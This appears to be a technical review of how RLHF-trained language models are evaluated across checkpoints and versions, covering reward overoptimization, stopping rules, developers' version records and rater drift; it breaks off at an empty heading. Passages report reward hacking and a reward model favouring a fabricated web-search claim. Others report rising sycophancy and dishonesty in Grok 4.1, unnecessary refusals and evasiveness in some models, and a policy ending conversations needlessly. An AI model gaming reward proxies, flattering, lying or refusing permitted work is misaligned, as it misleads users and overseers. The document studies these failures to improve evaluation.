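Outside a simulation, no gold model is available to score every checkpoint. The split-data test by Bai and colleagues is a substitute that needs no new votes. They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against a reward model trained on one half of their comparisons, then scored the policies with a reward model trained on the other half. Scores from different reward models have no common zero, so they subtracted each reward model's average score on a fixed set of held-out samples.

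The two scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples. Policies trained against small reward models eventually did badly when a 52-billion-parameter model scored them, and large scoring models separated good policies from bad ones more clearly than small ones did.

The 150,000-sample figure applies only to that experiment. Each reward model was trained on half the data. More data usually delays overoptimization, so the scores might have diverged later if the reward model had used the full dataset.

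A more serious limitation is that the two reward models can make the same mistakes. Suppose that quality has a variance of 1 across responses, and that the errors common to both models and the errors specific to each model each have a variance of 0.5. If all of these are normal and independent, a policy that raises the training model's score by 2 units raises the other model's score by 1.5 units and true quality by only 1. The test therefore detects only half of the gap between the training model's score and true quality. If all the errors were common to both models, the two scores would agree perfectly however much the policy exploited those errors.

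The two reward models are likely to share errors, because both halves of the data contain choices by the same raters, under the same instructions, about responses from the same models. A response unlike any of these is unfamiliar to both reward models. Bai and colleagues found an example in a comparison they wrote themselves. In one answer, the assistant admitted that it did not know how an American presidential election works. In the other, it claimed to have searched the web and gave a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes. Their reward models scored the second answer much higher. Agreement between the two halves is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, though a growing gap is good evidence of a problem.

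### Methods without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the policy directly to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Such methods may still overoptimize, even though the policy has no separate reward model to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained summarization models of three sizes, from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of restraint. GPT-4 judged their summaries against those in the dataset. Under weak restraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models typically did best after a quarter of a pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest models overoptimized soonest,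 and IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO or SLiC.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL distance. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve but can't show which law is right.

This happens because the training objective depends only on responses in the dataset. These methods treat the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model as an implicit reward. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and raters compared only the first two, choosing each once. DPO's objective is lowest when the policy gives these two equal probability, whether 50% each or zero each. If it gives them zero, the policy always writes the third response, which nobody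 has judged.

A developer using such a method has no useful proxy curve to watch. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither training loss nor implicit reward accuracy had a clear relationship with win rate. An outside judge has to compare checkpoints from within the first pass through the data, because the best one may come early.

### How far a given number of comparisons can go

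Gao and colleagues left open how the attainable gold reward depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed an answer in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(K, log M).

They model training as a choice among responses whose quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such responses is expected to be about σ√(2 log N) above average. A budget of K nats allows a choice among about e^K responses, for a gain of σ√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so the gain also can't exceed about σ√(2 log 2M). The smaller limit applies. The full version also accounts for only some comparisons being relevant to a given prompt.

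Doubling the KL budget raises the limit by 41% when comparisons are plentiful. Once the number of comparisons is the constraint, doubling it from 100,000 to 200,000 raises the limit by only 3%.

A gold model with 70 billion parameters compared responses to 1,000 prompts, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. The researchers found the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. The square root of log M was therefore no better than log M for that proxy, but it was clearly better for the 4-billion-parameter proxy. The trend held when random noise reversed a third of the choices.

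These results show convincingly that returns diminish steeply, but they are less convincing about why. The researchers made 300 comparisons for every prompt and increased M by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Much of the gain may come from the greater variety of prompts rather than from the number of comparisons.

The law also suggests a KL budget of about log M nats for M comparisons, or 11.5 nats for 100,000. This budget is unsuitable as a stopping distance for reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n sampling and an idealized reweighting of sampled responses, and left policy training and human votes to future work. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model on about 65,000 comparisons, which gives a budget of 11 nats, but their policy still beat human-written summaries at 18 nats.

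### Why KL distance does not compare training methods

Methods differ greatly in how much KL distance they use for the same improvement. Best-of-n sampling searches close to the starting model, and its distance grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, so the changes accumulate. In the illustrative case, gold reward peaked at similar levels for both methods, but at 55 nats for reinforcement learning and 6.25 nats for best-of-n. At 20 nats, the reinforcement learning run would still be improving, while best-of-n would be well past its peak, though it would need more than a billion samples per prompt to get that far.

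KL distance also increases with changes that don't affect quality. If a policy learns to begin every answer with a harmless word that the starting model began with once in 1,000 answers, its distance rises by 6.9 nats. A policy that learns to give a disastrous answer 1% of the time, when the starting model gave it once in a million, would add only about 0.08 nats.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger proxy reward than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. KL distance is still useful for comparing runs of the same method, where the peaks fell at consistent distances.

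### Reading a stopping point off the curves

The best point to stop training is the peak of the gold curve. The proxy and gold curves separate much earlier, because selection on noise opens a gap from the start. In the illustrative run, the gap is already 0.63 at 16 nats, while the gold reward still has some way to rise. Waiting for the proxy to level off can mean stopping too late. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true reward may begin to fall before the proxy stops improving, and recommends a protected source of evidence about quality that training does not optimize.

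Both laws imply that the curve is fairly flat near its peak. Dividing each curve by its own maximum removes the constants:

| d relative to its value at the peak | KL distance relative to the peak | Share of maximum gain, reinforcement learning | Share of maximum gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.41 | 2 | 92% | 83% |
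| 2 | 4 | 61% | 0% |

Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A developer who stops reinforcement learning after half the ideal number of steps therefore keeps 85% of the gain, while one who trains for twice the ideal number keeps 61%. When the developer can't tell from the votes where the peak is, the earlier checkpoint is safer.

A stopping rule also needs some assurance that a decline will continue. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, true reward has at most one peak or trough as optimization is strengthened through a single setting, so a reward that rises and then falls will not recover. A reinforcement learning run changes the policy in more complicated ways and may not meet these conditions, though the simulated runs usually had a single peak.

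*EvalStop* (2026) proposes ending a run after a set number of consecutive declines in an outside evaluation and keeping the best checkpoint. In simulations, this rule ended only 1.5% of healthy runs early. But the training curves were synthetic, with the declines modeled on Gao and colleagues' results, and human votes may be noisier than the simulated scores. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their measured win rates differed only by chance, two declines in a row would occur somewhere in the series 77% of the time, and three in a row 23% of the time. Comparing the newest checkpoint directly with the best so far, with enough votes to detect a decline that matters, is a more reliable way to decide when to stop.

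Another approach is to look for signs of reward hacking instead of a fall in quality. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping training when a detector signaled reward hacking gave better policies than training with an ordinary reward model, with or without a KL penalty. GPT-4 was the judge, so the result doesn't show that people would have chosen the same stopping point.

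Predicting the peak by fitting one of the laws to early checkpoints would require fewer votes, but the prediction is very sensitive to estimation error. In the illustrative reinforcement learning run, estimating b as 0.135 instead of 0.15 moves the predicted peak from 55 to 106 nats, by which point the true gold reward is already falling. A developer can use the prediction to decide where to save checkpoints more often, but still has to measure the gold reward on both sides of the predicted peak.

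## What developers' records of successive versions show

Developers of working products seldom run experiments in which only the amount of training varies. They change whatever seemed wrong with the last version, train a new one, and check whether it is better. Their reports are observational, so they provide stronger evidence that a version improved than of why it improved.

### How Meta chose between versions of Llama 2

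*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Raters wrote prompts and chose between responses from two variants of the model. Their comparisons came in 14 weekly batches, which grew from about 5,600 comparisons to about 249,000. As these came in, the team trained better reward models and then new versions of the chat model.

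In each round, the team trained several variants and chose among them using scores from its latest reward models. Human raters judged only the major versions. Selecting by reward model is faster and cheaper than human rating, but it can favor the variant that has best learned to exploit the reward models.

The team therefore checked the reward models in two ways. Three raters scored a set of responses on a seven-point scale, and the average reward rose with their scores. The team also scored the policies with a second reward model, trained on a variety of public comparison datasets. They saw no divergence between its scores and those of the main reward models, and suggested that regular updates may have prevented it. However, the main reward models were also trained on public datasets, so they could share errors with the second model.

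As a last check, Meta included responses from both the old version and the new one in the next round of rating. Raters could then compare the two versions as part of their ordinary work, on new prompts, with the same people judging both at the same time. A developer who copies this should use the same sampling settings for both versions, because Meta varied the randomness of responses to get more diverse training data. Win rates from different rounds also aren't comparable, since Meta asked raters to write harder prompts as the project went on. The paper describes this check but does not give its results.

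The team found one regression by examining the responses. Although the versions were improving overall, V3 was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. The team had trained it only on responses sampled from V2. Later versions also trained on the best responses from all earlier rounds, which largely solved the problem.

The reward models were least reliable on close comparisons. The helpfulness model matched the raters on 80.7% of pairs where they called one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where they found a negligible difference or were unsure. These close pairs became much more common as the policy improved. Raters' choices on them are partly arbitrary, so no scorer could match them very often. But a developer choosing between two similar candidates most needs help with such pairs.

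### Llama 2 against ChatGPT

Meta tracked Llama 2's progress by comparing each version with ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2 ahead on both from V3 onward. Touvron and colleagues warn that these models may be biased toward Llama 2, so they also used GPT-4 as a judge. The GPT-4 results were less favorable, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Chance could move a win rate by about 4 percentage points on the helpfulness prompts and 2.5 on the safety prompts, so a lead of this size is unlikely to be noise.

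Human raters found a much smaller difference between the largest Llama 2 chat model and ChatGPT. They compared the two on about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each prompt. Llama 2 won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%. Excluding ties, its win rate was 52.6%, which implies a lead of 18 Elo points. A 60% win rate would imply a lead of 70. The human raters and GPT-4 judged different prompts, so using GPT-4 as the judge may not account for the whole difference between their results.

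If each prompt counts as one independent comparison, a 3.5-point margin between wins and losses is about 2.7 standard errors. Llama 2 was therefore probably ahead under the test's conditions, but the result depended heavily on them. Meta gave both models the same system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. When it repeated the test with no system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2's share of wins rose from 36% to 44%, and its share on single-turn prompts rose to nearly 49%. A developer who changed the baseline's settings between tests of two versions could easily mistake such a shift for progress.

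This test compared finished models with competitors. The published curve from V1 to V5 comes entirely from reward models and GPT-4, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement people would have noticed at each step.

### Versions rated by both people and GPT-4

Two academic projects had both kinds of judge evaluate several versions. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained Alpaca-7B, an open model, in three rounds to produce Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The researchers trained a model on each set of judgments, then trained the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its expected harmfulness below a limit.

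The total gains from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 were:

| Quality | Judge | Elo gain | Implied win rate against Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | People | 364 | 89% |
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | 245 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | People | 238 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | 268 | 82% |

Human judges and GPT-4 both found that the two qualities improved a great deal, and Dai and colleagues describe the two judges as almost consistent. But the judges disagree about which quality improved more, and their helpfulness scores differ by 119 points, which makes the odds of Beaver-v3 winning twice as high with human judges as with GPT-4. GPT-4 was adequate for confirming a gain this large, but a disagreement of that size would hide most differences between neighboring checkpoints.

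The choice of test prompts may also have exaggerated the gain in harmlessness. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model and collected prompts that exposed its weaknesses. They trained on most of these and put a tenth in the evaluation set. An earlier version is at a disadvantage on prompts chosen because it failed on them, while later versions had trained on similar attacks. Raters flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation set as harmful and only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. But the set also contained prompts from other sources, and selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

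Raters agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). If disagreement comes from random errors, a developer would need about 40% fewer votes to detect a true difference in helpfulness than to detect an equal difference in overall preference.

The second project followed progress round by round. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for up to five rounds. Before each round, they retrained the reward model to separate the latest policy's responses more clearly, without collecting new human comparisons. Raters who did not know which model had written each response compared every round's policy with the starting model. Counting ties as half a win, the win rates were:

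| Round | Harmlessness, people | Harmlessness, GPT-4 | Helpfulness, people | Helpfulness, GPT-4 | Summaries, people | Summaries, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 66% | 63.5% | 65% | 62% | 56.5% |
| 2 | 77% | 80.5% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 63% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 83% | 83% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 70.5% | 74% |
| 4 | 81.5% | 79.5% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 75% | 76% |

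Both judges put the peak in the same round on every task and found a decline afterward. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method has an upper limit. This is plausible, partly because the policy's text temporarily became less predictable in the fourth round of dialogue training while the proxy reward kept rising. They took this as a sign that the reward was becoming unreliable.

The votes themselves are weaker evidence of a decline. Each of the two dialogue tests used about 100 prompts. The largest drop in people's votes, 7 percentage points on helpfulness, is about 1.6 standard errors. On harmlessness, the third-round policy had 72 wins and 6 losses and the fourth-round policy had 68 wins and 5 losses, so the fourth round's win rate is lower if ties are included but slightly higher, at 93% to 92%, if they are excluded. GPT-4's agreement adds little, since it judged the same kind of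 comparison and chance differences in the responses would affect both judges.

GPT-4 agreed with people 91% of the time, and people agreed with one another 93% of the time. These rates are far above the 60% to 77% in the earlier projects, probably in part because later rounds were much better than the starting model. They don't show that GPT-4 could have chosen between the third and fourth rounds. According to the printed instructions for the summarization test, GPT-4 also had to assess potential harm, while people judged overall quality, so the close match on summaries may be partly luck.

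### xAI's comparison on live traffic

Developers with many users can test a new version on the requests those users send. Before releasing Grok 4.1 in November 2025, xAI spent two weeks quietly sending a growing share of its traffic to preliminary builds and running blind pairwise comparisons. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that the new model won 64.78% of these comparisons against the previous production model. That is a lead of about 106 Elo points, much larger than most gains between successive versions.

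The announcement gives no sample size or margin of error, and it doesn't explain how xAI counted ties or whether users or AI models made the choices. With 1,000 independent votes, the margin would be about 3 percentage points either way, so the two decimal places don't show that the result is precise. The announcement refers to "builds" in the plural, so the result may average several candidates, and the released one could be better or worse than that average.

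Rankings on LMArena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, gave some outside confirmation. The two configurations of Grok 4.1 ranked first and second there under code names, while Grok 4 ranked 33rd. The site's visitors are a different group from Grok's own users, so their votes make it more likely that people really did prefer the new model.

The safety record from the same day is less favorable. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) contains no human preference comparison and relies on automated tests:

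| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning first | Grok 4.1, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 7% | 19% | 23% |
| Dishonesty under pressure | 43% | 49% | 46% |

The sycophancy test measures how often a model goes along with a user who suggests a wrong answer to a question. The dishonesty test uses 1,000 questions to check whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to lie. If xAI asked each model those questions once, the rise from 43% to 49% is about 2.7 standard errors, while the rise to 46% could easily be chance. The sycophancy rates, however, roughly tripled.

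xAI notes that training against sycophancy reduced it, which can be true even though the released model was more sycophantic than Grok 4. A developer following only the preference result would have seen clear progress, as OpenAI did before it withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o earlier that year.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbots

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is a fuller record, covering 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter production model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven versions mainly with raters before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight on live users. Meta aimed to make conversations more engaging, so "better" means something narrower here than in most alignment work.

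Before launch, raters talked to characters and compared the old and new versions' responses at every turn. The conversation then continued from one of the two responses, chosen at random regardless of which one the rater preferred. Random choice treats the versions equally, unlike Bai and colleagues' rule of continuing from the preferred response, but neither version writes a whole conversation.

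Raters preferred each new version to the one before it, but only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. The reward model predicted 53.6% to 57.6%, overstating every gain. Some overstatement is normal even without exploitation of the reward model. An evaluation needs about 3,100 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 52.5%, and nearly half a million to have the same chance of detecting 50.2%.

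A fixed opponent provides a useful check on such small steps. Against GPT-4o, the win rate rose from 37.4% for V3 to 46.2% for V7, a gain of about 63 Elo points over four updates. If each version had beaten the previous one 52.5% of the time, the gains would add up to 70 points. The two sets of results are compatible if most updates were near the top of the range. The comparison with GPT-4o shows much more clearly that the model was improving.

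Some setbacks still did not show up in raters' overall preferences. Unnecessary refusals peaked at over 30% on internal prompts in V5 and V6, and the share of responses that a language model judged to violate a character's instructions rose from 17.9% in V4 to 22.2% in V5. Yet raters slightly preferred both V5 and V6 to the versions before them. Meta corrected both problems in later versions because it was tracking them separately from overall preference.

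After launch, Meta replaced side-by-side human judgments with week-long A/B tests that randomly assigned users to the new or the current version. It measured how often users engaged and, among those who did, how much. Seven of the eight deployed versions improved on both measures. If each version had been equally likely to help or hurt, at least seven of the eight would have helped only 3.5% of the time.

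V12 was the exception, as users engaged about as often as before and the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%. Its responses also contained far more emojis. A reward model trained on user traffic had rated V12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations had done so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that V12's training had overfitted to the first model. They now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. The next three versions stayed within this limit and did better, but a threshold based on one failure may not suit another product. Disagreement between the two reward models is probably a more useful warning sign.

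Old reward models also predicted raters' choices poorly on new data. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 matched 60.8% of raters' choices in live conversations from its own latest batch, but only 50% to 51% in the next three batches, which is no better than guessing. Reward models trained on those later batches matched 63% to 67%. A developer therefore can't use the same reward model indefinitely to measure a series of versions. Dai and colleagues dealt with this by training a common scorer on comparisons from all three rounds, which is possible only once the rounds are over.

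### What live comparison can fix

Comparing two versions live removes several differences that can distort an ordinary record of versions. If a developer tests both during the same week on randomly assigned traffic, changes in the users or their requests affect both equally. The prompts also come from real use, so the developer doesn't have to guess what users will ask. Showing one person both responses also removes differences between users, but it reveals only which response that person prefers at that moment. Assigning each user to one version can reveal effects that build up over many conversations.

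Users' reactions are still only a proxy for quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), also from Meta, researchers trained a reward model to predict when users would react to a message with a heart, then trained two policies, one giving this prediction moderate weight and the other heavy weight. They tested both on live users against a baseline, with at least a million prompts for each, and measured the same reaction. Users gave more hearts to the policies that weighted the prediction more, in line with the offline predictions. But when the researchers read the heavily weighted policy's responses, they found that it had also begun to end conversations unnecessarily. More traffic would have made the estimate of the rise in hearts more precise without revealing this problem.

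Some measures can mislead even when users are randomly assigned to versions. Meta's second measure, the amount of engagement, is an average over only the users who engaged at all. Suppose that 100 users send 10 messages each, and a new version attracts 10 more people who send 2 each. Nobody has become less engaged, but the average falls from 10 messages to 9.3. A developer can avoid this by also reporting the average over everyone assigned to each version.

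A series of weekly comparisons doesn't reliably measure total progress. V9 may beat V8 on August's requests and V10 may beat V9 on October's, but neither result shows how V10 would do against V8 on the same requests. Developers could make that comparison by keeping a small share of traffic on the old version, as long as it is safe enough to keep running.

### Why a better version doesn't identify its cause

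Live tests can show that one version outperforms another in current use, but versions usually differ in many ways. Between V4 and V5 of Llama 2, Meta added a second training algorithm while also collecting more comparisons and harder prompts. *Safe RLHF* changed its mix of prompts every round. Meta's character chatbot began generating images on request in V9 and unprompted in V10, so part of the rise in engagement came from a new product feature. Nie and colleagues say that model updates do not account for all the cumulative growth.

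The developers' most informative results about training come from tests that changed one thing at a time. They trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In a live test, the model trained on recent prompts produced 10.6% more engagement than the other. In a similar test of two reinforcement learning methods, how often users engaged differed by 1.52%. Results like these can guide the next training run in ways that a comparison between V9 and V10 cannot.

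Developers also choose which versions and results to publish. Meta selected the best of several candidates before each deployment, so its seven successes in eight reflect selection as well as training. The A/B tests then collected new data, so the live results aren't inflated in the way the highest of several noisy scores would be. Wang and colleagues chose the best round for each task by its win rates against the starting model and reported those same win rates, which are therefore probably a little too high.

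Even automated test results can stop being comparable across versions when the test changes. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that its earlier refusal results had mistakenly covered only English prompts, so they were not comparable with the new multilingual ones. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) then used a modified version of the dishonesty test. That model's training also included penalties for harmful tendencies, and a language model judged how severe they were. A change in the dishonesty score between the two cards could therefore come from the model or from the test. To distinguish these effects, a developer has to run the old model on the new test, which is possible only if the old checkpoint is still available.

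## How raters change during a project

Raters are part of the test and can change as much as the prompts or the scoring. Stiennon and colleagues warned of "labeler drift", a gradual shift in the criteria raters apply as new people join and existing ones gain experience. Drift matters most when a developer tests each checkpoint as training produces it. If raters compare an early checkpoint with the starting model in March and a later one with the same starting model in September, the difference in win rate reflects any change in the raters as well as the change in the model.

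### Causes of drift

New people may join the team, the same people may learn the task or tire of it, the developer may rewrite the instructions, and better models may raise raters' expectations. Each of these can bias a later checkpoint's result:

| Cause | Effect on the votes | Bias in the later checkpoint's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| New people join | The team's average taste changes | Up or down, depending on the newcomers' taste |
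| Raters learn | Fewer random errors | Away from 50%, so a lead looks larger |
| Raters tire | More random errors | Toward 50%, so a lead looks smaller |
| Instructions change | Raters reward different qualities | Toward the model that fits the new instructions better |
| Better models raise expectations | Raters notice flaws they used to accept | Either way |

As raters learn to make fewer errors, a later checkpoint can appear better than an earlier one even if it isn't. Suppose that error-free raters would prefer each checkpoint to the starting model 60% of the time. Raters who make errors in 25% of comparisons give the early checkpoint a win rate of 55%. If their error rate has fallen to 13% when they judge the later checkpoint, they give it a win rate of 57%.

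Replacing raters can have a larger effect. If 20 raters vote equally often, and five who prefer the later checkpoint half the time are replaced by five who prefer it 70% of the time, that checkpoint's win rate rises by 5 percentage points.

The effect of higher expectations depends on the rating format. On a seven-point scale, a rater who is used to good answers may give a 5 to a response they would once have given a 6, so the later checkpoint looks worse than it is. In a direct comparison with the starting model, the rater applies the stricter standard to both responses. The gap between them may widen because the rater now notices the starting model's flaws, or narrow because both responses now seem poor and the choice becomes almost random.

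### Different people, same texts

The best evidence about new raters comes from another task, rating short stories. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had online raters score the same 200 human-written stories on three weekdays. Three people rated each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The settings and required qualifications stayed the same, but nobody could take part on more than one day.

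| | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance to the prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Day 2 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Day 3 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |

On the second day, raters agreed no more often than they would by chance. The paper describes that day's ratings as lower across the board, but relevance ratings were unchanged and likability ratings were higher. On the third day, relevance ratings were significantly lower than on the first two. If the three days had been used to rate three successive checkpoints, a developer might have concluded that the third checkpoint was worse at following prompts.

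Careless raters explain part of the difference. When Karpinska and colleagues removed everyone who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, the second day's coherence score rose from 3.92 to 4.33. A few people also rated more than half of the stories, so one or two of them could move a day's average.

Comparisons should be less sensitive to such changes than scores are, because a lenient rater is lenient toward both responses. In the same study, raters who saw only one kind of story gave similar scores to human writing and to the output of GPT-2, an early language model. When they saw both kinds side by side, they scored the human stories significantly higher. However, careless voting still distorts comparisons by pulling every win rate toward 50%.

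A few raters can supply most of the data in a preference project. When Bai and colleagues first reviewed their raters on Mechanical Turk, about 20 of them had supplied roughly 80% of the data. They kept a selected group from that site and also hired people on Upwork, a freelancing site. They caution that they did not keep the pool of raters fixed.

### Practice and fatigue

Some developers change their raters deliberately. Stiennon and colleagues gave new raters immediate feedback on practice comparisons, and later drew 10–20% of each person's questions from a shared pool. They used disagreements on these questions to help raters improve, and dismissed the weakest. Discussion can change judgments considerably. The researchers agreed on about 65–80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Such training improves the votes but makes early and late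 ones less comparable.

Bai and colleagues believed that their raters had probably improved during the project. They also suspected that raters who had done the task many times may have moved on to more esoteric conversations, because the researchers discouraged repetition. When raters write the prompts, a change in their interests means that later checkpoints are tested on different prompts, even if the raters' standards stay the same.

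Performance can also decline within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined records of an image-labeling task in which 2,571 people each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session for 18 people. If everyone had the average accuracy of 94.9%, chance would produce only one or two such falls. Other people stayed accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures did not cause the decline.

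Nine of the 18 passed the attention checks mixed in with the pictures, so a developer who relied on such checks would have missed them. One of these nine fell to about 15% accuracy for roughly 20 pictures and then recovered.

These 18 people were only 0.7% of the pool and hardly affected its average. In a team of eight, however, one rater who starts choosing at random lowers a win rate of 66% to 64%. Order matters too. If a developer always puts the newest checkpoint at the end of a session, raters judge it when they are most tired.

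### Hidden repeats

A developer can detect changes in individual raters by showing them some items twice without telling them. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of writing style. Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which paper each came from. They worked in two batches on different days, and in each batch, 40 items from early in a rater's sequence came up again later.

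The raters gave the same label both times in 76% and 84% of cases. A rater whose labels change equally often in both directions is inconsistent but not drifting. The first rater changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it, while the second changed two to it and none from it. Neither result is clear evidence of drift.

Yet the second rater labeled 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The difference is about 2.1 standard errors if the labels are independent. The repeated items could not show this increase because both copies of each item were in the same batch, and the rate was flat within each batch. A developer who wants to compare March votes with September votes has to repeat March items in September.

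The first rater found the fault at a stable rate across the two batches but at a higher rate in a later set of different items. Zamaraeva and colleagues interpret this as possible sensitization, since reading many examples can make a person better at noticing a fault. They mixed papers from 2019 and 2026 in random order, so any such drift affected both groups, and the comparison between the groups is more reliable than either group's rate. Mixing outputs from old and new checkpoints has the same benefit.

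### What new instructions did to harmlessness ratings

Rewriting the instructions can change which model wins even if the raters stay the same. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) rewrote theirs when they tested Anthropic's models for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*. Earlier instructions had asked raters to choose the more harmless response. The new ones added that, if two responses were similarly harmless, raters should prefer the one that engaged with the request and explained its objections over the more evasive one.

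Under the new instructions, a policy trained on human feedback to be both helpful and harmless lost harmlessness points late in training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues suspect it was becoming more evasive. Its reward model had learned from votes collected under the old instructions, which probably favored evasion, so training rewarded behavior that the new instructions penalized. An automatic scorer of harmful content rated the same policy less and less harmful throughout training, which supports the view that the decline came from the new standard and not from more dangerous answers.

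The new standard also seems to have narrowed the harmlessness gap between policies. In the earlier project, the policy trained to be helpful and harmless had a much larger lead over the one trained only to be helpful. The researchers believe that penalizing evasiveness raised the helpful-only policy's rating and lowered the other's. If so, a developer who combined the two projects' results would see the benefit of harmlessness training appear to shrink even if the responses had stayed the same.

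The size of this effect is uncertain because other things changed too. The earlier raters came from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and the new ones from the company Surge AI. The new policies also started from improved language models. To isolate the effect of the instructions, the researchers would have needed similar raters to judge the same responses under both versions of the instructions. Kundu and colleagues later kept the rule against evasiveness, and it likewise lowered the harmlessness rating of their broad-principle policy.

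### Evidence for raised expectations

The evidence that better models make raters stricter is weaker. It comes from Bai and colleagues, who found smaller rating gaps between their starting models than an earlier Anthropic study had found. Before the new test, the raters had mostly been talking to better models trained with RLHF, but the pool of raters may also have changed since the earlier study.

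But the main reason the researchers give is a change in sampling. The earlier study used top-p sampling, which limits a model to its most probable next words. The researchers stopped using it because their RLHF policies gave better responses without it, and they stopped using it for the starting models too. The two studies also prepared the starting models differently. Either change could have altered the responses, so the smaller gaps don't show that expectations had risen.

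Having current raters vote on the earlier study's stored responses could have shown which explanation was more likely. If they had also found small gaps between those responses, the raters would probably have been the cause. If they had found the original large gaps, the cause would more likely have been the change in sampling or preparation.

Raters may also adjust to how common a fault is. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some 2019 papers in their second batch partly because a category's share of a sample can affect how readily people apply that category. Raters who now rarely see false statements might similarly start to penalize merely vague ones. A developer can keep the mix of good and bad responses similar from batch to batch, which is easier if old checkpoints stay in the test.

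### Repeating an anchor comparison

In an anchor comparison, raters judge the same pair of models or texts in every batch. The pair doesn't change, so a change in the win rate beyond chance means that the raters have changed. Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare summaries from their supervised baseline with human-written ones in most batches, and the raters' preference between the two stayed relatively constant, within noise.

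This is reassuring about large shifts, but the anchor seems to have changed. The supervised baseline went through four main versions. The training data contain 5,404 comparisons of human-written summaries with the first version, 12,779 with the second, 438 with the third and 1,335 with the fourth. The comparisons with the first version all predate the first reward model, and those with the second all predate the second reward model. If the baseline improved while raters became stricter toward it, the two changes could have canceled out, leaving the win rate steady.

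The later anchors also had fewer votes. With 438 votes, the margin of error on a win rate is nearly 5 percentage points either way, so moderate drift could have gone unnoticed. A developer who has to replace an anchor can avoid a break in the record by running the old and new anchors together for at least one batch.

### Correcting a win rate

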